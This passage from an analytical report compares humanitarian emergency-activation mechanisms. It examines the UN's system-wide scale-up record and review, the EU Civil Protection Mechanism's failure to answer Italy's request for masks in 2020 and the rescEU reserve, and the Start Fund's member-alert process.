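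Complexity is the most awkward of the five criteria, because it can count in favour of activation even where a scale-up can do little about it. For example, sending more coordinators to the capital won't open a road that an armed group has closed. Some of Tyler and Gorgeu's interviewees supported the activations in Ethiopia and Haiti partly as a way to press the authorities for better access. Many others thought a scale-up would raise expectations there and then fail to meet them. Interviewees also described some activations as a last resort, used when leaders felt they had to do something and had no other collective tool.

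### The procedure for infectious disease

The separate procedure for outbreaks is based on the International Health Regulations, the agreement under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). The committee has used this procedure three times, for Ebola in 2019, for Covid-19 in 2020 and for Ebola again in 2026. Only the Covid-19 activation covered the whole world.

WHO declares emergencies separately from the scale-up, and either can come first. In 2019 the scale-up began in June, and WHO declared an international emergency in July. For Covid-19, WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, and the scale-up followed in April. In 2026, WHO declared its emergency on 17 May, according to UNICEF's *Ebola Virus Disease* (2026). In a briefing to governments, Fletcher dated the scale-up to 9 June (*Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026). The procedure thus adds a second declaration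 made by one official, although agencies can respond to an outbreak without waiting for either.

### What activation sets off

A declaration automatically starts a series of steps with deadlines. The table lists the main steps alongside what Tyler and Gorgeu found in Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Haiti and Somalia.

| Deadline | Step required | What happened in the four countries |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours after the onset | A Humanitarian Coordinator arrives and emergency funds go out | All four had a new deputy coordinator, in Ethiopia before the declaration, and grants from the UN's emergency fund before or around activation |
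| 72 hours after activation | Clusters open, with coordinators and information managers | Strong growth in Afghanistan and Somalia, slower in Haiti, visa problems in Ethiopia |
| Day 5 | An urgent appeal to donors, called a Flash Appeal | Only Afghanistan launched one as part of the scale-up |
| Month 5 | A peer review to help the country team correct its course | Often late; Afghanistan's came out after about nine months |
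| Before the end | A transition plan for returning to normal operations | No interviewee could recall one in use |
| Months 9 to 12 | An independent evaluation | Those for Ethiopia and Afghanistan were still forthcoming in February 2024 |

The early steps seem to work better than the later ones, as one would expect of an alarm, but the principals would use the later steps to judge whether to end a scale-up. When the consultants wrote, the evaluation of the Ethiopian response was nearly two years overdue and the scale-up had already ended.

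The country teams must also set benchmarks for what the scale-up should achieve. Afghanistan's team began with more than 30. Somalia's covered 16 areas, with indicators, reporting dates and a named body responsible for each target. In Ethiopia, the first set didn't match the actual response, and the team had largely stopped following it after two months. Elsewhere, teams copied some benchmarks from other countries.

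Agencies commit to giving the crisis priority but keep control of their own emergency procedures. In Haiti, only five of eight UN bodies declared an internal emergency, two of them before the system-wide declaration. OCHA, the Coordinator's own office, did not declare one. Its staff said that a declaration usually carries a lot of weight but that limits, including budgets, still apply.

All the UN agencies in the review refer to the committee's protocols in their own emergency rules. The Food and Agriculture Organization goes furthest, committing to activate automatically if it hasn't already, though it reserves the right to act on its own analysis. None of the charities refers to the protocols. How much a scale-up binds the committee's members therefore depends on how close they are to the UN.

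### The record since 2013

The next table lists activations under both systems. Most entries up to January 2024 come from Tyler and Gorgeu. The entries for Lebanon and for Syria in 2024, and the end date for Sudan, come from OCHA's *The Pulse of Humanitarian Coordination 2024* (2025).

| System | Crisis | Start | End | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | Syria, conflict | Jan 2013 | Dec 2018 | 72 |
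| Level 3 | Philippines, typhoon | Nov 2013 | Feb 2014 | 3 |
| Level 3 | Central African Republic, conflict | Dec 2013 | May 2015 | 18 |
| Level 3 | South Sudan, conflict | Feb 2014 | May 2016 | 28 |
| Level 3 | Iraq, conflict | Aug 2014 | Dec 2017 | 41 |
| Level 3 | Yemen, conflict | Jul 2015 | Mar 2018 | 33 |
| Level 3 | DR Congo, conflict | Oct 2017 | May 2018 | 8 |
| Scale-up | Mozambique, cyclones | Mar 2019 | Jun 2019 | 3 |
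| Scale-up | DR Congo, Ebola | Jun 2019 | Mar 2020 | 10 |
| Scale-up | Worldwide, Covid-19 | Apr 2020 | Jan 2021 | 9 |
| Scale-up | Ethiopia, conflict | Apr 2021 | 2 Oct 2023 | 30 |
| Scale-up | Afghanistan, Taliban takeover | Sep 2021 | Mar 2023 | 19 |
| Scale-up | Ukraine, conflict | 5 Mar 2022 | Around Jan 2024 | About 22 |
| Scale-up | Somalia, drought | Aug 2022 | 2 Oct 2023 | 14 |
| Scale-up | Türkiye, earthquake | 14 Feb 2023 | 17 May 2023 | 3 |
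| Scale-up | Syria, earthquake | 14 Feb 2023 | 1 Aug 2023 | 6 |
| Scale-up | Haiti, conflict | 17 Apr 2023 | 14 Sep 2023 | 5 |
| Scale-up | DR Congo, conflict | 16 Jun 2023 | 31 Dec 2023 | 6.5 |
| Scale-up | Sudan, conflict | 29 Aug 2023 | Dec 2025 | About 28 |
| Scale-up | Lebanon, conflict | Oct 2024 | Apr 2025 | 6 |
| Scale-up | Syria, conflict | Dec 2024 | Jun 2025 | 6 |
| Scale-up | DR Congo, Ebola | 9 Jun 2026 | Running in Sept 2026 | – |

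Two rows differ from the consultants' table, which contradicts itself. For Ukraine, the consultants give an end date of March 2023 but a length of 22 months, and they note that expiry was still under discussion in January 2024. March 2023 was probably a scheduled expiry date that the committee let pass, since the annexes to their paper list Ukraine as active on 27 September 2023. OCHA doesn't include Ukraine among the scale-ups of 2024, and its *Cluster coordination at national level* treats the Ukraine scale-up as ended. An end around the turn of 2024 fits all of this, but no exact date is available.

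The consultants say the Sudan scale-up began on 29 August 2023 and had lasted 15 months by January 2024. The figure looks like a mistake, since only five months had passed. They give the end date in brackets as 28 February 2024, but that was when the first six months ended. OCHA's dates show that the scale-up continued for almost two more years.

A smaller discrepancy is that the annexes list Haiti as active on 27 September 2023, two weeks after the end date in the table. The count of 11 activations by early 2024 includes the Türkiye and Syria earthquake response once, but the table lists it in two rows. OCHA's overview covers operations in 2024, so the table could be missing an activation from 2025 or 2026.

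Even with those gaps, the new system has produced shorter activations. The seven L3s averaged 29 months, and the 14 completed scale-ups averaged about 12. But the first Ebola activation ran slightly past the nine-month maximum, and those for Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Ukraine, Somalia and Sudan ran well past it, with Sudan's lasting about three times the limit.

The four scale-ups that began between April 2021 and August 2022 all lasted more than a year, but of the seven that began between February 2023 and December 2024, only Sudan's lasted much longer than six months. The committee may have become stricter or chosen crises where scale-ups were easier to end. Some scale-ups, such as Türkiye's, also ended because the declaration had achieved what it could.

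The table shows only the declarations that the Coordinator made. Neither the consultants nor OCHA lists Gaza, for instance, where war began in October 2023. The protocol doesn't rank crises by severity, so a crisis's absence from the list doesn't mean the committee thought it less serious. But without a public list of the crises the principals considered and turned down, outsiders cannot easily count the emergencies the system missed.

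### What the consultants found

The emergency directors asked for the review in 2023, when several scale-ups were running at once and some seemed impossible to end. Glyn Tyler of the research group Humanitarian Outcomes and Raphael Gorgeu of HERE Geneva interviewed 63 people, including almost all the emergency directors, as well as donors, cluster coordinators and staff in the four focus countries. They also compared the dates of system-wide declarations with the dates of the agencies' own declarations.

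Tyler and Gorgeu state that their work is not an evaluation. The system keeps no complete data on staff sent or results achieved, so they could not measure how much a declaration added to what agencies would have done anyway. They also heard from too few national governments and local organisations. Many of their interviewees help to decide on activations, so their praise for the mechanism should be treated with caution. Their accounts of how it goes wrong are more credible, because they have less reason to exaggerate its failures.

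The interviewees agreed that declarations brought more staff to the affected countries. A cluster lead in Afghanistan described gaining a full-time information team and coordinators for seven regions. Staffing in Somalia also grew substantially. But in Haiti, internal funds paid for one coordinator for six weeks, with little prospect of funding for a permanent post. Global cluster coordinators had about 150 posts below national level to fill in countries with active scale-ups. Posts outside capitals were hard to fill everywhere, and UN security limits on staff numbers in Somalia and Haiti directly counteracted the declarations.

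Declarations also changed how country teams behaved. In Ethiopia and Afghanistan, UN agencies had worked closely with governments on development before the crises. Headquarters used the scale-up to push the agencies towards independent relief work, which in Ethiopia meant dealing with all sides in the war. Staff said a declaration motivated them and made agencies work together more closely.

The interviewees said these effects fade after about six months. Few expected many extra staff after that, so an extension seldom renewed the surge. According to OCHA, the share of clusters with dedicated staff in 2024, after the scale-ups had ended, was down to 73% in Afghanistan, 75% in Ukraine and 77% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it rose to 45% in Haiti and rose slightly to 86% in Ethiopia. Some of the capacity evidently outlasts a scale-up, though these figures don't show how much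 of it the declaration created.

### Declarations as signals

The fourth effect, which does not fade, is the public signal a declaration sends. Agencies treat it as a sign that a crisis is among the worst in the world, as they did L3s. One emergency director told the consultants, "There is no better way to ring the bell." Another supported the declaration for Haiti because the country had long received little attention.

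Some staff hoped that the signal would bring in money, but donors were sceptical. One said that hunger data had already shown Somalia to be in serious trouble, and that the declaration only supported a decision it had already made. Another had backed the scale-up in Haiti, but its government had no new money to give. The urgent appeals of 2022 show how much donors' own interests matter. Haiti's appeal raised 9.9% of the sum requested, while Ukraine's raised 87.1%. Tyler and Gorgeu could not test the link between declarations and funding statistically, but they found no automatic link.

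Donors' behaviour over Ukraine suggests that declarations can affect them. Interviewees said there was little willingness to tell the Ukrainian government and its allies that the crisis had become a lower priority. One emergency director recalled that "Ukraine donors were against deactivation" and that the Coordinator was not going to defy them. Donors may well set their budgets without considering scale-ups and still dislike the publicity when one ends.

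OCHA staff also feared that ending Ethiopia's scale-up would suggest to the government that all was well, when agencies still couldn't reach many of the people in need. Officials in Afghanistan, where the scale-up had largely succeeded, worried about losing attention and money to newer crises. They held a closed meeting to discuss why they would not meet some benchmarks and whether to end the scale-up anyway.

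The protocol gives little guidance on when to end a scale-up. A scale-up should end when it cannot solve the remaining problems, but the protocol doesn't cover a country where the extra staff haven't arrived after six months. Deactivation has been simple mainly after sudden disasters, such as the cyclones in Mozambique, where the peak had clearly passed.

A single declarer seems to make these pressures worse. An official who alone can end an activation is an obvious target for lobbying and will have to answer for any later deterioration. By contrast, the Charter's project managers close activations without anyone reading much into it, because an activation is little indication of how a disaster compares with others.

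Running many scale-ups at once also weakens each of them, because the same experienced staff have to cover them all. Tyler and Gorgeu report a peak of five at once in 2023. Five is the correct count for March, but by the dates in their table, six were running from mid-June until the start of August. They leave open whether the committee should limit the number, but think it should judge each crisis on need, however many are already running.

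### Remedies and what the committee has done

Interviewees' preferred remedy was automatic expiry. The 2018 protocol already has a version of this but allows an extension, which would be removed. The Coordinator would announce the end date on the first day, and could make a new declaration if the crisis became much worse. Tyler and Gorgeu thought this logical but politically hard to accept, because people would still see the end of a scale-up as a loss of interest. A softer option would keep extensions but make them harder to obtain.

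Another idea was a watch list of countries on alert without a scale-up, either because conditions were getting worse or because an activation had just ended. It would give agencies another way to draw attention to a crisis and take some pressure off the decision to end a scale-up. Visits by senior officials and targeted press statements could do the same. But a watch list might also become another ranking, with arguments over which countries come off it.

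The consultants also suggested benchmarks that a country could meet within six months, proper transition plans, and an agreement on sharing data between agencies. They raised the possibility of splitting the mechanism so that a country could get extra staff without the political signal. At present a declaration brings all its effects at once, whether or not the country needs them.

There is no published sign that the committee has formally adopted automatic expiry or the watch list. Its own short description, IASC's *Emergency Response*, still includes the three-month extension. The activations for Lebanon and for Syria in 2024 ended after six months, as the consultants would have wanted, but the Sudan scale-up continued for nearly two years after their paper came out. Short activations had already become more common in 2023, before the paper, so that increase can't be attributed to it.

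Funding has probably had more influence since then. The *Humanitarian Year in Review* (2025) put funding for UN-coordinated plans that year at less than half the 2022 amount and, after inflation, about the same as in 2016. According to allAfrica, total humanitarian funding fell by 30% between 2022 and 2025, to $33 billion. OCHA reports that the cuts have significantly reduced capacity for relief and coordination, both of which a scale-up draws on.

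Fletcher responded with a programme of reforms called the Humanitarian Reset. At the principals' meeting in June 2025, he listed the steps already taken, which included cutting duplication, giving more power and pooled money to local leaders, simplifying the clusters and speeding up transition planning (IASC 2025). The last step addresses a gap the consultants had found, though the meeting summary doesn't connect it to scale-ups. Simplifying the clusters works against the scale-up mechanism, whose most reliable effect has been to give them more staff.

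The reset has also made ranking more open. Response plans now concentrate on the people in the most acute need, an approach planners call hyper-prioritisation. In 2026 that means 87 million of the 239 million people who need help by the UN's count. In the 2023 interviews, agency staff had rejected any formal ranking of suffering as wrong. If plans now rank need openly, agencies may have less reason to use declarations to do so. But they may also compete harder for declarations, since being left out now has worse consequences.

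The Ebola scale-up is the first known activation since the cuts began. The UN's population fund declared its own emergency two days after the system-wide one. UNFPA (2026) still called it a "Level 3", more than seven years after the committee dropped the name. In July, a month after activation, Fletcher said responders needed to move faster. By his September briefing, agencies had working hubs in the towns of Bunia and Beni, and he had allocated more than $57 million from the UN's emergency fund to the country and its neighbours. He linked the Humanitarian Coordinator's authority over a single response directly to the reset.

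The outbreak had nevertheless reached six provinces and killed more than 40 health workers, and Fletcher said the virus was moving faster than the response. Donors had supplied just over $1 billion of the $2.1 billion the UN wanted for the country, including $300 million for Ebola. The scale-up will expire by 9 December 2026 unless the committee extends it, and the rules allow an extension of only three months.

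## The EU Civil Protection Mechanism and Italy's request of 2020

Under the European Union's Civil Protection Mechanism, a country starts the response by asking for help, and no official has to agree that its crisis is exceptional. Other governments then decide whether to send aid. In February 2020 Italy used the mechanism to request protective equipment against Covid-19, and according to its ambassador to the EU, no member state responded.

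### From request to offer

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the mechanism in October 2001. All 27 member states belong to it, along with ten other countries, including Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine. According to the Commission, any country in the world can call on it, as can the UN, its agencies and other relevant international organisations.

Requests go to the Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Brussels, whose staff work around the clock. *Decision No 1313/2013/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), the law behind the mechanism, defines a disaster as any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property. This includes disease outbreaks, industrial accidents and the consequences of terrorism. A country can ask for help before a disaster strikes. In practice the mechanism also responds to wars, which the Charter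 excludes.

The centre forwards each request to contact points in the other states through a shared information system. The law sets no test of severity at this stage, but it requires the centre to forward requests only "as appropriate", which leaves the Commission some discretion. Staff also gather information on the disaster and can invite particular states to send what the requesting country needs. Each government must promptly decide whether it can help and tell the requesting country its terms. The requesting country accepts the offers it wants and directs the teams when they arrive. Its request lapses after 90 days unless it gives new reasons for needing help.

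No government has to make an offer. Some register teams and equipment in advance in the European Civil Protection Pool and receive EU money for training, upgrades and repairs. But they still make the final decision on each deployment and can recall a team for an emergency at home. They have promised less than a requester might assume, as have the Charter's members, who task their satellites only if they can.

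The EU pays up to 75% of transport costs for ordinary offers, and up to 75% of all operating costs for teams from the pool. The requesting country normally pays the rest, unless the assisting state agrees to cover it. This probably discourages frivolous requests, whereas users of the Charter pay nothing. If a member state requests the same help for the same type of disaster three times in three years, the Commission normally has to ask what that state is doing to prevent such disasters, and can then send experts or make recommendations. This review doesn't delay the response to the requests.

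Many parties can request help through the mechanism, but only the affected state can do so for a disaster inside the EU. UNOSAT can activate the Charter when a country's own authorised user does not, but EU law gives nobody a similar right to ask on behalf of a member state. If the affected government is slow to ask, its neighbours have to rely on its legal duty to warn them of disasters that could cross the border. As the European Emergency Number Association (EENA, 2026) notes, the EU's treaties give it only a supporting role in civil protection, and warning the public is a job for national governments.

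### The record since 2001

The mechanism was activated 64 times in 2025. The most common causes over the years have been disease outbreaks, wildfires, floods, conflict, cyclones and earthquakes. Requests in 2025 included help with the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, wildfires in Europe, and storms in countries as far apart as Ireland and Vietnam. Member states can also use the mechanism to bring their citizens home, and about 1,700 people left the Middle East with its support that year.

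By February 2026 the Commission had counted more than 830 activations since 2001. By October the total was more than 900, from 160 countries and eight international organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks 25 years of disaster response after 900 global calls*. Both totals are rounded, but they imply about 60 or more activations in eight months, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025.

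The mechanism's largest operation has been for Ukraine. All 27 member states and six of the other participants offered help, including generators, medical supplies and shelter equipment. By January 2026, hospitals across Europe had treated almost 4,800 Ukrainian patients evacuated with the mechanism's help. Most of the countries sending help have had hospitals and warehouses working normally, whereas in early 2020 Italy's neighbours expected to need the same goods as Italy within weeks.

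### Italy's request

The fullest accounts are two investigations from July 2020, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Crisis at the commission* (2020) and an article in the Taipei Times (2020). They share some material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. The table gives the main dates.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Member states send China 56 tonnes of supplies |
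| 26 February | Italy asks for protective equipment and the Commission circulates the request |
| 3 March | France requisitions all stocks and production of protective masks |
| 4 March | Germany bans exports of protective equipment |
| 10 March | Italy's ambassador complains publicly that no EU country has responded |
| 12 March | A joint purchase by member states fails to find a supplier |
| 15 March | A commissioner announces that French and German supplies are on their way |
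| Mid-March | The Commission says it will pay for a shared stockpile of masks |
| 8 June | The first masks from the joint purchase arrive |

Accounts differ slightly on what Italy wanted. The Bureau mentions masks in one place and protective equipment in general in another, while the ambassador, Maurizio Massari, spoke of medical equipment. Italian hospitals were also short of gloves, aprons and ventilators, but masks were the most urgent item.

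Massari made his complaint in a Politico article, which the Washington Examiner reported in *'Not a single EU country' responded to Italian plea for help*. He later said, in an interview for *The EU Is Abandoning Italy in Its Hour of Need*, that the Commission had forwarded the appeal to the member states but "it didn't work." Janez Lenarčič, the commissioner for crisis management, whose staff circulated the request, also said that no member state had responded, so the claim does not rest only on an ambassador who was seeking help. Beaucillon (2020), an academic study, calls the request "a dead letter".

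Beaucillon reports that France and Germany authorised exports only after Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, intervened. On 15 March, 18 days after the request, Breton told Italy that respirators and medical supplies were on their way, according to IPS Journal. Italy's recorded deaths had risen from 11 on the day of the request to 1,441 on 14 March. Nobody can say how many of those people a prompt delivery of masks would have saved, and many had probably caught the virus before any delivery could have arrived.

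### Why no state answered

Lenarčič blamed a lack of equipment more than a lack of solidarity. Governments had let their emergency stocks run down for years. France had 1.7 billion protective masks in 2011 and 117 million by early 2020. Belgium ordered the destruction of 38 million in 2017 and never replaced them. At a meeting of public health experts on 18 February, a German official warned that the market for protective equipment was "empty".

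France's stock of 117 million masks was still large. By some estimates Europe needed about 10 million masks a day in April, so the French stock alone would have covered the continent for nearly 12 days. France and Germany must also have had other goods worth keeping at home, or they would not have needed to restrict them. Fifteen member states imposed restrictions at some point in the outbreak. Luigi Scazzieri, quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *EU fiscal response to cornavirus pandemic taking shape after shaky start* (2020), says several states banned exports because they feared needing the equipment themselves. Supplies were short, and no government thought it had enough to give any away. Scazzieri's explanation fits the evidence better than Lenarčič's, which spares the governments he had to work with.

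Throughout February, Lenarčič's team had used the same mechanism to send China masks and gloves donated by member states, including 1.5 tonnes from Italy on 14 February. The last flight left Vienna on 23 February with 25 tonnes on board, three days before Italy asked for help and got nothing. Apart from what was on the aircraft, stocks can't have changed much in those three days. The difference was that northern Italy now had an outbreak with no clear link to China, and governments could see that their own hospitals might be next.

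Poor information made things worse. In late January the Commission's health department, relying on what member states told it, had found a "strong level of preparedness". Stella Kyriakides, the health commissioner, repeatedly asked for figures on stocks and intensive care beds, but according to Lenarčič she never received complete ones. He said later that the real situation became clear only when nobody responded to Italy. The request was therefore somewhat useful as a test of the system, though the lack of response hurt Italy.

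Italy's government asked for help when only 11 people had died, the Commission passed the request on, and the crisis was as serious as Italy feared. The failure came after activation. Easy activation ensures that a request is heard, but whether help follows depends on what the other members can spare and how safe they feel giving it up. Letting more parties activate the mechanism would not have helped. If Spain and France had also asked for masks that week, the centre would have had three requests to circulate but no additional masks.

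Voluntary networks work much like insurance. Members can easily help one another as long as their emergencies come at different times, and a wildfire in Portugal seldom coincides with a flood in Poland. But a pandemic hits everyone within weeks. One source who helped set up the EU's reserve told the Bureau that solidarity eventually stops working in such cases, because every state is busy with its own emergency.

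### A reserve paid for by the EU

The Commission's stockpile of masks was part of rescEU, which predates Covid-19. The EU created rescEU in March 2019 as a last resort for disasters that overwhelm both national resources and the pool, according to EU Monitor's *Decision 2019/420* (2019). It added the medical stockpile in 2020. Member states bought and stored the masks, while the Commission paid most of the cost and managed their distribution.

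The stockpile was far too small at first. By July 2020 it had supplied about 350,000 masks, less than an hour's worth at Europe's estimated rate of use in April. The source who had worked on rescEU also thought it would have helped if the Commission had been able to buy supplies itself. A 2021 amendment now allows this in urgent cases, though states still have the primary responsibility for responding to disasters (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2021/836*, 2021).

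The reserve has expanded well beyond masks and is now meant for wildfires, disease outbreaks, forced displacement, damage to energy supplies, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The EU is also paying for a permanent firefighting fleet of 22 aeroplanes and five helicopters.

The most important difference from the pool is that the Commission decides when to send rescEU equipment and when to bring it back, in close coordination with the country that asked and the country that hosts the equipment. It also decides between conflicting requests. The host can use the equipment for its own purposes only when the mechanism doesn't need it. Any country can still ask for help, but the Commission allocates this part of it. A government that wants to keep a rescEU aircraft at home because it fears fires next week can argue its case, but the Commission makes the final decision.

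A large exception applies until the end of 2027. The EU can subsidise national aircraft and other equipment and count them as part of rescEU, but the state that supplied them decides whether to send them and can hold them back for an emergency at home. In a crisis like that of 2020, these states could have refused Italy just as every other state did. Since the EU is still acquiring its permanent fleet, many of the aircraft that have flown for rescEU so far were probably on these terms, although the Commission doesn't usually specify this when it announces deployments.

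The EU does not always pay the full cost of rescEU, although the Commission describes it as "fully financed by the EU". The EU covers the cost of keeping rescEU's permanent equipment ready and the full operating cost outside the EU. Inside the EU, it pays 75% of operating costs, or 100% for rare disasters with a very high impact.

### The fires of 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence on rescEU's recent performance comes from wildfires. The 2025 season was the EU's worst on record, with more than a million hectares burnt (European Commission, *Record number of wildfires in 2025 calls for stronger EU action*, 2026). By 18 August that year, countries had activated the mechanism 16 times for wildfires, as many as in all of 2024 (EU Reporter, *EU Civil Protection Mechanism responds to multiple wildfires across the continent*, 2025).

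Bulgaria received aircraft from six countries that summer, including rescEU planes stationed in Sweden. At about the same time, the Commission sent rescEU aircraft to Albania from Bulgaria and other countries. Czech, Croatian and Italian aircraft went to both Albania and Montenegro. Montenegro also received aircraft through direct offers from Serbia, Hungary, and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

Fires burned another 623,470 hectares in the EU between the start of summer 2026 and early September, according to WeBalkans' *EU Civil Protection Mechanism* (2026). Countries activated the Mechanism for wildfires 12 times that summer and received 24 firefighting planes, 17 helicopters and 835 firefighters. When Serbia requested help in August, the EU sent four rescEU helicopters based in Czechia, Romania and Slovakia, and Germany and Romania sent ground crews, according to the European Commission's *EU sends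 urgent support to Serbia as wildfires intensify* (2026). Bulgaria, which had needed help a year earlier, sent aircraft to Albania again and stationed crews in Greece before any fire broke out there (Podtepeto's *ЕС стартира нова кампания за готовност при бедствия и европейска солидарност*, in Bulgarian).

These deployments show that states will lend scarce equipment during a bad fire season, even when they have fires of their own. They don't test the situation Italy faced, because Sweden and Czechia were not in the same danger as Bulgaria and Albania. It is also hard to tell how often the mechanism falls short, because the Commission publishes the number of activations and the aircraft it sent, but not how many aircraft each country asked for or how long it waited. An activation that brought two helicopters when a country needed ten would look like a success in the totals.

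Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in August 2026 that Europe must prepare for "a new era of simultaneous disasters", according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen warns of worsening disaster risks, touts preparedness* (2026). A reserve that could equip every member state at once would amount to a second set of national stockpiles, and governments were unwilling to maintain the first. A smaller reserve could still help a good deal, because even a pandemic doesn't reach every country at the same time. In late February 2020, a few million masks under the Commission's control could have gone to Italy while most other member states had few known cases.

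The EU may soon have more money for this. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in July 2025, would replace the mechanism's law, add support for health emergencies and provide €10.68 billion for 2028 to 2034. In November 2026 the European Parliament asked for €12.42 billion, with 40% for civil protection, 40% for health emergencies and 20% kept flexible, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises* (2026). The budget for 2021 to 2027 was about €3.3 billion, including up to €2.06 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but it covered fewer kinds of work.

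## The Start Fund, where any member organisation can raise an alert

Any member of the Start Fund can raise an alert about a crisis, and a small group of other members then has about a day to decide whether to release money for it. The money comes from a common pot that donors have already paid into. Italy's neighbours, by contrast, could ignore its request for masks in 2020 because the masks belonged to them.

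### The network and its pot

The fund belongs to the Start Network, a group of aid organisations that began in 2010 as a British consortium hosted by Save the Children UK and became an independent charity in 2019. According to its *Trustees Report and Financial Statements* (2025), the network has 134 members on six continents, from large international charities to local ones.

The network launched the fund in April 2014 for crises that larger funds tend to overlook. It pays for responses to underfunded small and medium-sized emergencies and to sudden deterioration in long-running crises, and for early action before forecast disasters. Several European governments and a number of foundations contribute. They oversee risk through a separate council, but the Scottish Government's *Humanitarian funding review* notes that no donor sits on the committees that allocate money or choose projects.

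The fund's threshold is unusual because a crisis can presumably be too big or too well known to qualify. Deciding what counts as overlooked is not easy. In *Start Fund Involvement in Under the Radar Crises*, an analysis of alerts from 2017, the research group Humanitarian Outcomes found that some alerts added to a relief effort already under way, while others concerned a place or problem that existing efforts did not cover. It proposed defining "under the radar" crises by this distinction, and thought the fund needed to discuss how to balance its different aims.

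### One alert, hour by hour

Start Network's *Start Fund Handbook* (2023) describes the procedure. Alert 805, for flooding in Afghanistan, is an example of its use and probably dates from spring 2024.

The timetable starts when a member, alone or with others, raises an alert by emailing a short note on the crisis and what the fund could add. The note is not yet a request for a particular project. Members may consult one another beforehand but don't need anyone's agreement. The fund's staff review the note and circulate it to the whole network. They accept alerts seven days a week during British office hours, but ask for them by Wednesday morning so that the later stages don't fall at a weekend. A member that raises one later in the week has to justify the timing.

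During the first 24 hours, all members should answer an online survey, even if they don't work in the affected country. They report what they know, whether they intend to respond, whether the fund should activate and how much it should spend. The alert goes no further unless at least one member or its partner can respond. Staff may ask a third party for a briefing to check the facts in the alert.

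Committee members on a duty rota then decide by consensus or majority. They have no strict checklist, but they must refuse if they conclude that the local government or other local organisations can cope. They must also refuse if the country is not on the official list of aid recipients, unless donors make an exception. Staff can decide instead if the survey gives a strong answer either way or the sum is small. According to Start Network's record of the Afghanistan alert, the committee voted unanimously to activate and allocated £400,000.

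Members then have 24 hours to submit short proposals. An applicant must already work near the crisis or have a partner there, and must be able to start within seven days. Projects normally last up to 45 days, or 60 for forecast crises and in countries where the network has local members.

In the final 24 hours, between four and seven people from member or partner organisations in the country or region choose the projects. They usually have 90 minutes to two hours to read the proposals before meeting online. Nobody from an organisation that has applied can take part. In the Afghan case, the selectors discussed government restrictions and the permits projects would need, then funded two of the three proposals, from Islamic Relief and Christian Aid. The awards came to £204,934, about half of what the first committee had allocated. The allocation is therefore a limit, and the selectors don't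 have to spend it all.

The 72 hours end when the award is made, and the transfer can come later. The member must first sign a letter, and the handbook allows one business day for this in some places and three in others. Save the Children UK, which held the money, then had 24 hours to start the transfer, not counting weekends and British public holidays. Members could begin spending before the money arrived, which helps a large charity with reserves more than a small one without them.

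The trustees gave notice that Save the Children's role would end in October 2025. The main steps appear unchanged, since Start Network's *Funding Opportunity*, a notice from June 2026, still refers members to "the standard Start Fund allocation process".

### Who can receive the money

As a guide, the committee allocates no more than £1 million to one alert. A member in the top tier of the network's financial and legal checks can receive up to £300,000, and one in the middle tier up to £100,000. The middle tier's limit has been contentious, so an external evaluation published by Start Network (2023) examined whether to keep it. The handbook retained it later that year.

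Members in the lowest tier could raise alerts but could not receive money from the fund. Start Network's *Tier 1 Pilot Launches to Expand Funding Access* (2026) announced a trial that will give eligible members of this tier in India, Pakistan, South Sudan, Somalia and Guatemala access to the fund until December 2027. Even with the trial, more organisations can raise alerts than can receive funding.

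### Why the alarm is open and the spending is not

A member that raises an alert obliges the rest of the network to consider the crisis quickly, but it can't release money. An authorised user of the Charter has more power, because its request needs only to be genuine and complete for satellites to start work. Strictly speaking, the fund has neither distributed triggering nor a single declarer. Many bodies can demand a decision, as they can with a UN scale-up, but in the fund a few of their peers decide instead of a single official.

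This division makes sense because an unnecessary alert does much less harm than an unnecessary activation. If each of the 134 members spent half an hour on the survey, an unnecessary alert would take up 67 hours of staff time across the network, whereas an unnecessary activation could use up several hundred thousand pounds that the next crisis might need. The network can therefore let any member raise an alert, as long as somebody else checks before the money goes out.

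A second reason for a check, which hardly arises with satellite maps, is that the member that raises an alert often gets some of the money. Christian Aid raised the fund's first alert and was one of the seven charities that shared the grant. That is not improper, since an organisation already working in a place is likely to notice a crisis there and be able to help. But it gives members an incentive to overstate needs, and their peers are well placed to notice when they do.

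The rota also spreads the responsibility for refusing, because the decision-makers change every eight weeks or so and no one person is a constant target for lobbying. The disadvantage is that a member with an urgent case may face a stricter group in March than it would have in May.

### The record since 2014

Start Network's *Start Fund Impact Report 2024* (2024) counts 804 alerts up to 22 April 2024, of which 582 (72%) led to activation. Some of the others may have failed because no member could respond, rather than being refused on the merits. Still, more than a quarter of alerts released no money, a far larger share than the Charter's unsuccessful requests in 2024. The table shows how the totals have grown.

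| Period | Alerts | Money disbursed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to end of 2022 | More than 660 | £107 million |
| Launch to end of 2023 | – | More than £128 million |
| Launch to 22 April 2024 | 804, with 582 activated | More than £135 million |
| 2024 alone | 126 | More than £20 million |

The first row comes from Start Network's *Annual Report and Accounts 2022* (2022) and the second from its *Annual Report 2023*. The trustees' report for 2024 gives a ten-year total of £127 million, which is probably out of date because the network had reported a higher total a year earlier. The figures for people helped are less reliable. The cumulative total should not fall, but it was 27 million in the 2022 report, more than 26 million in the 2023 report and more than 25 million in the 2024 report. The impact report gives 26.5 million near the beginning and more than 130 million at the end, which may be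 an amount in pounds mistakenly reported as a number of people.

The first alert, on 1 April 2014, concerned people displaced by the civil war in South Sudan. The committee activated the fund within 24 hours and allocated £425,000. The charities wanted to stockpile supplies before the rainy season cut off some areas. Some people questioned whether that counted as emergency response, but the peers who chose the projects thought it did. Later alerts have covered floods, landslides, an Ebola outbreak and a heatwave in Gaza.

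### Alerts before the crisis

Members have been able to raise alerts based on a forecast since 2016. By April 2024 the fund had activated 115 of these, about a fifth of all activations. Forecast-based alerts rose from 12% of all alerts in 2016 to 23% in 2023, according to the impact report. The 2023 annual report gives 23% as their share of funding, so one of the two figures may be mislabelled.

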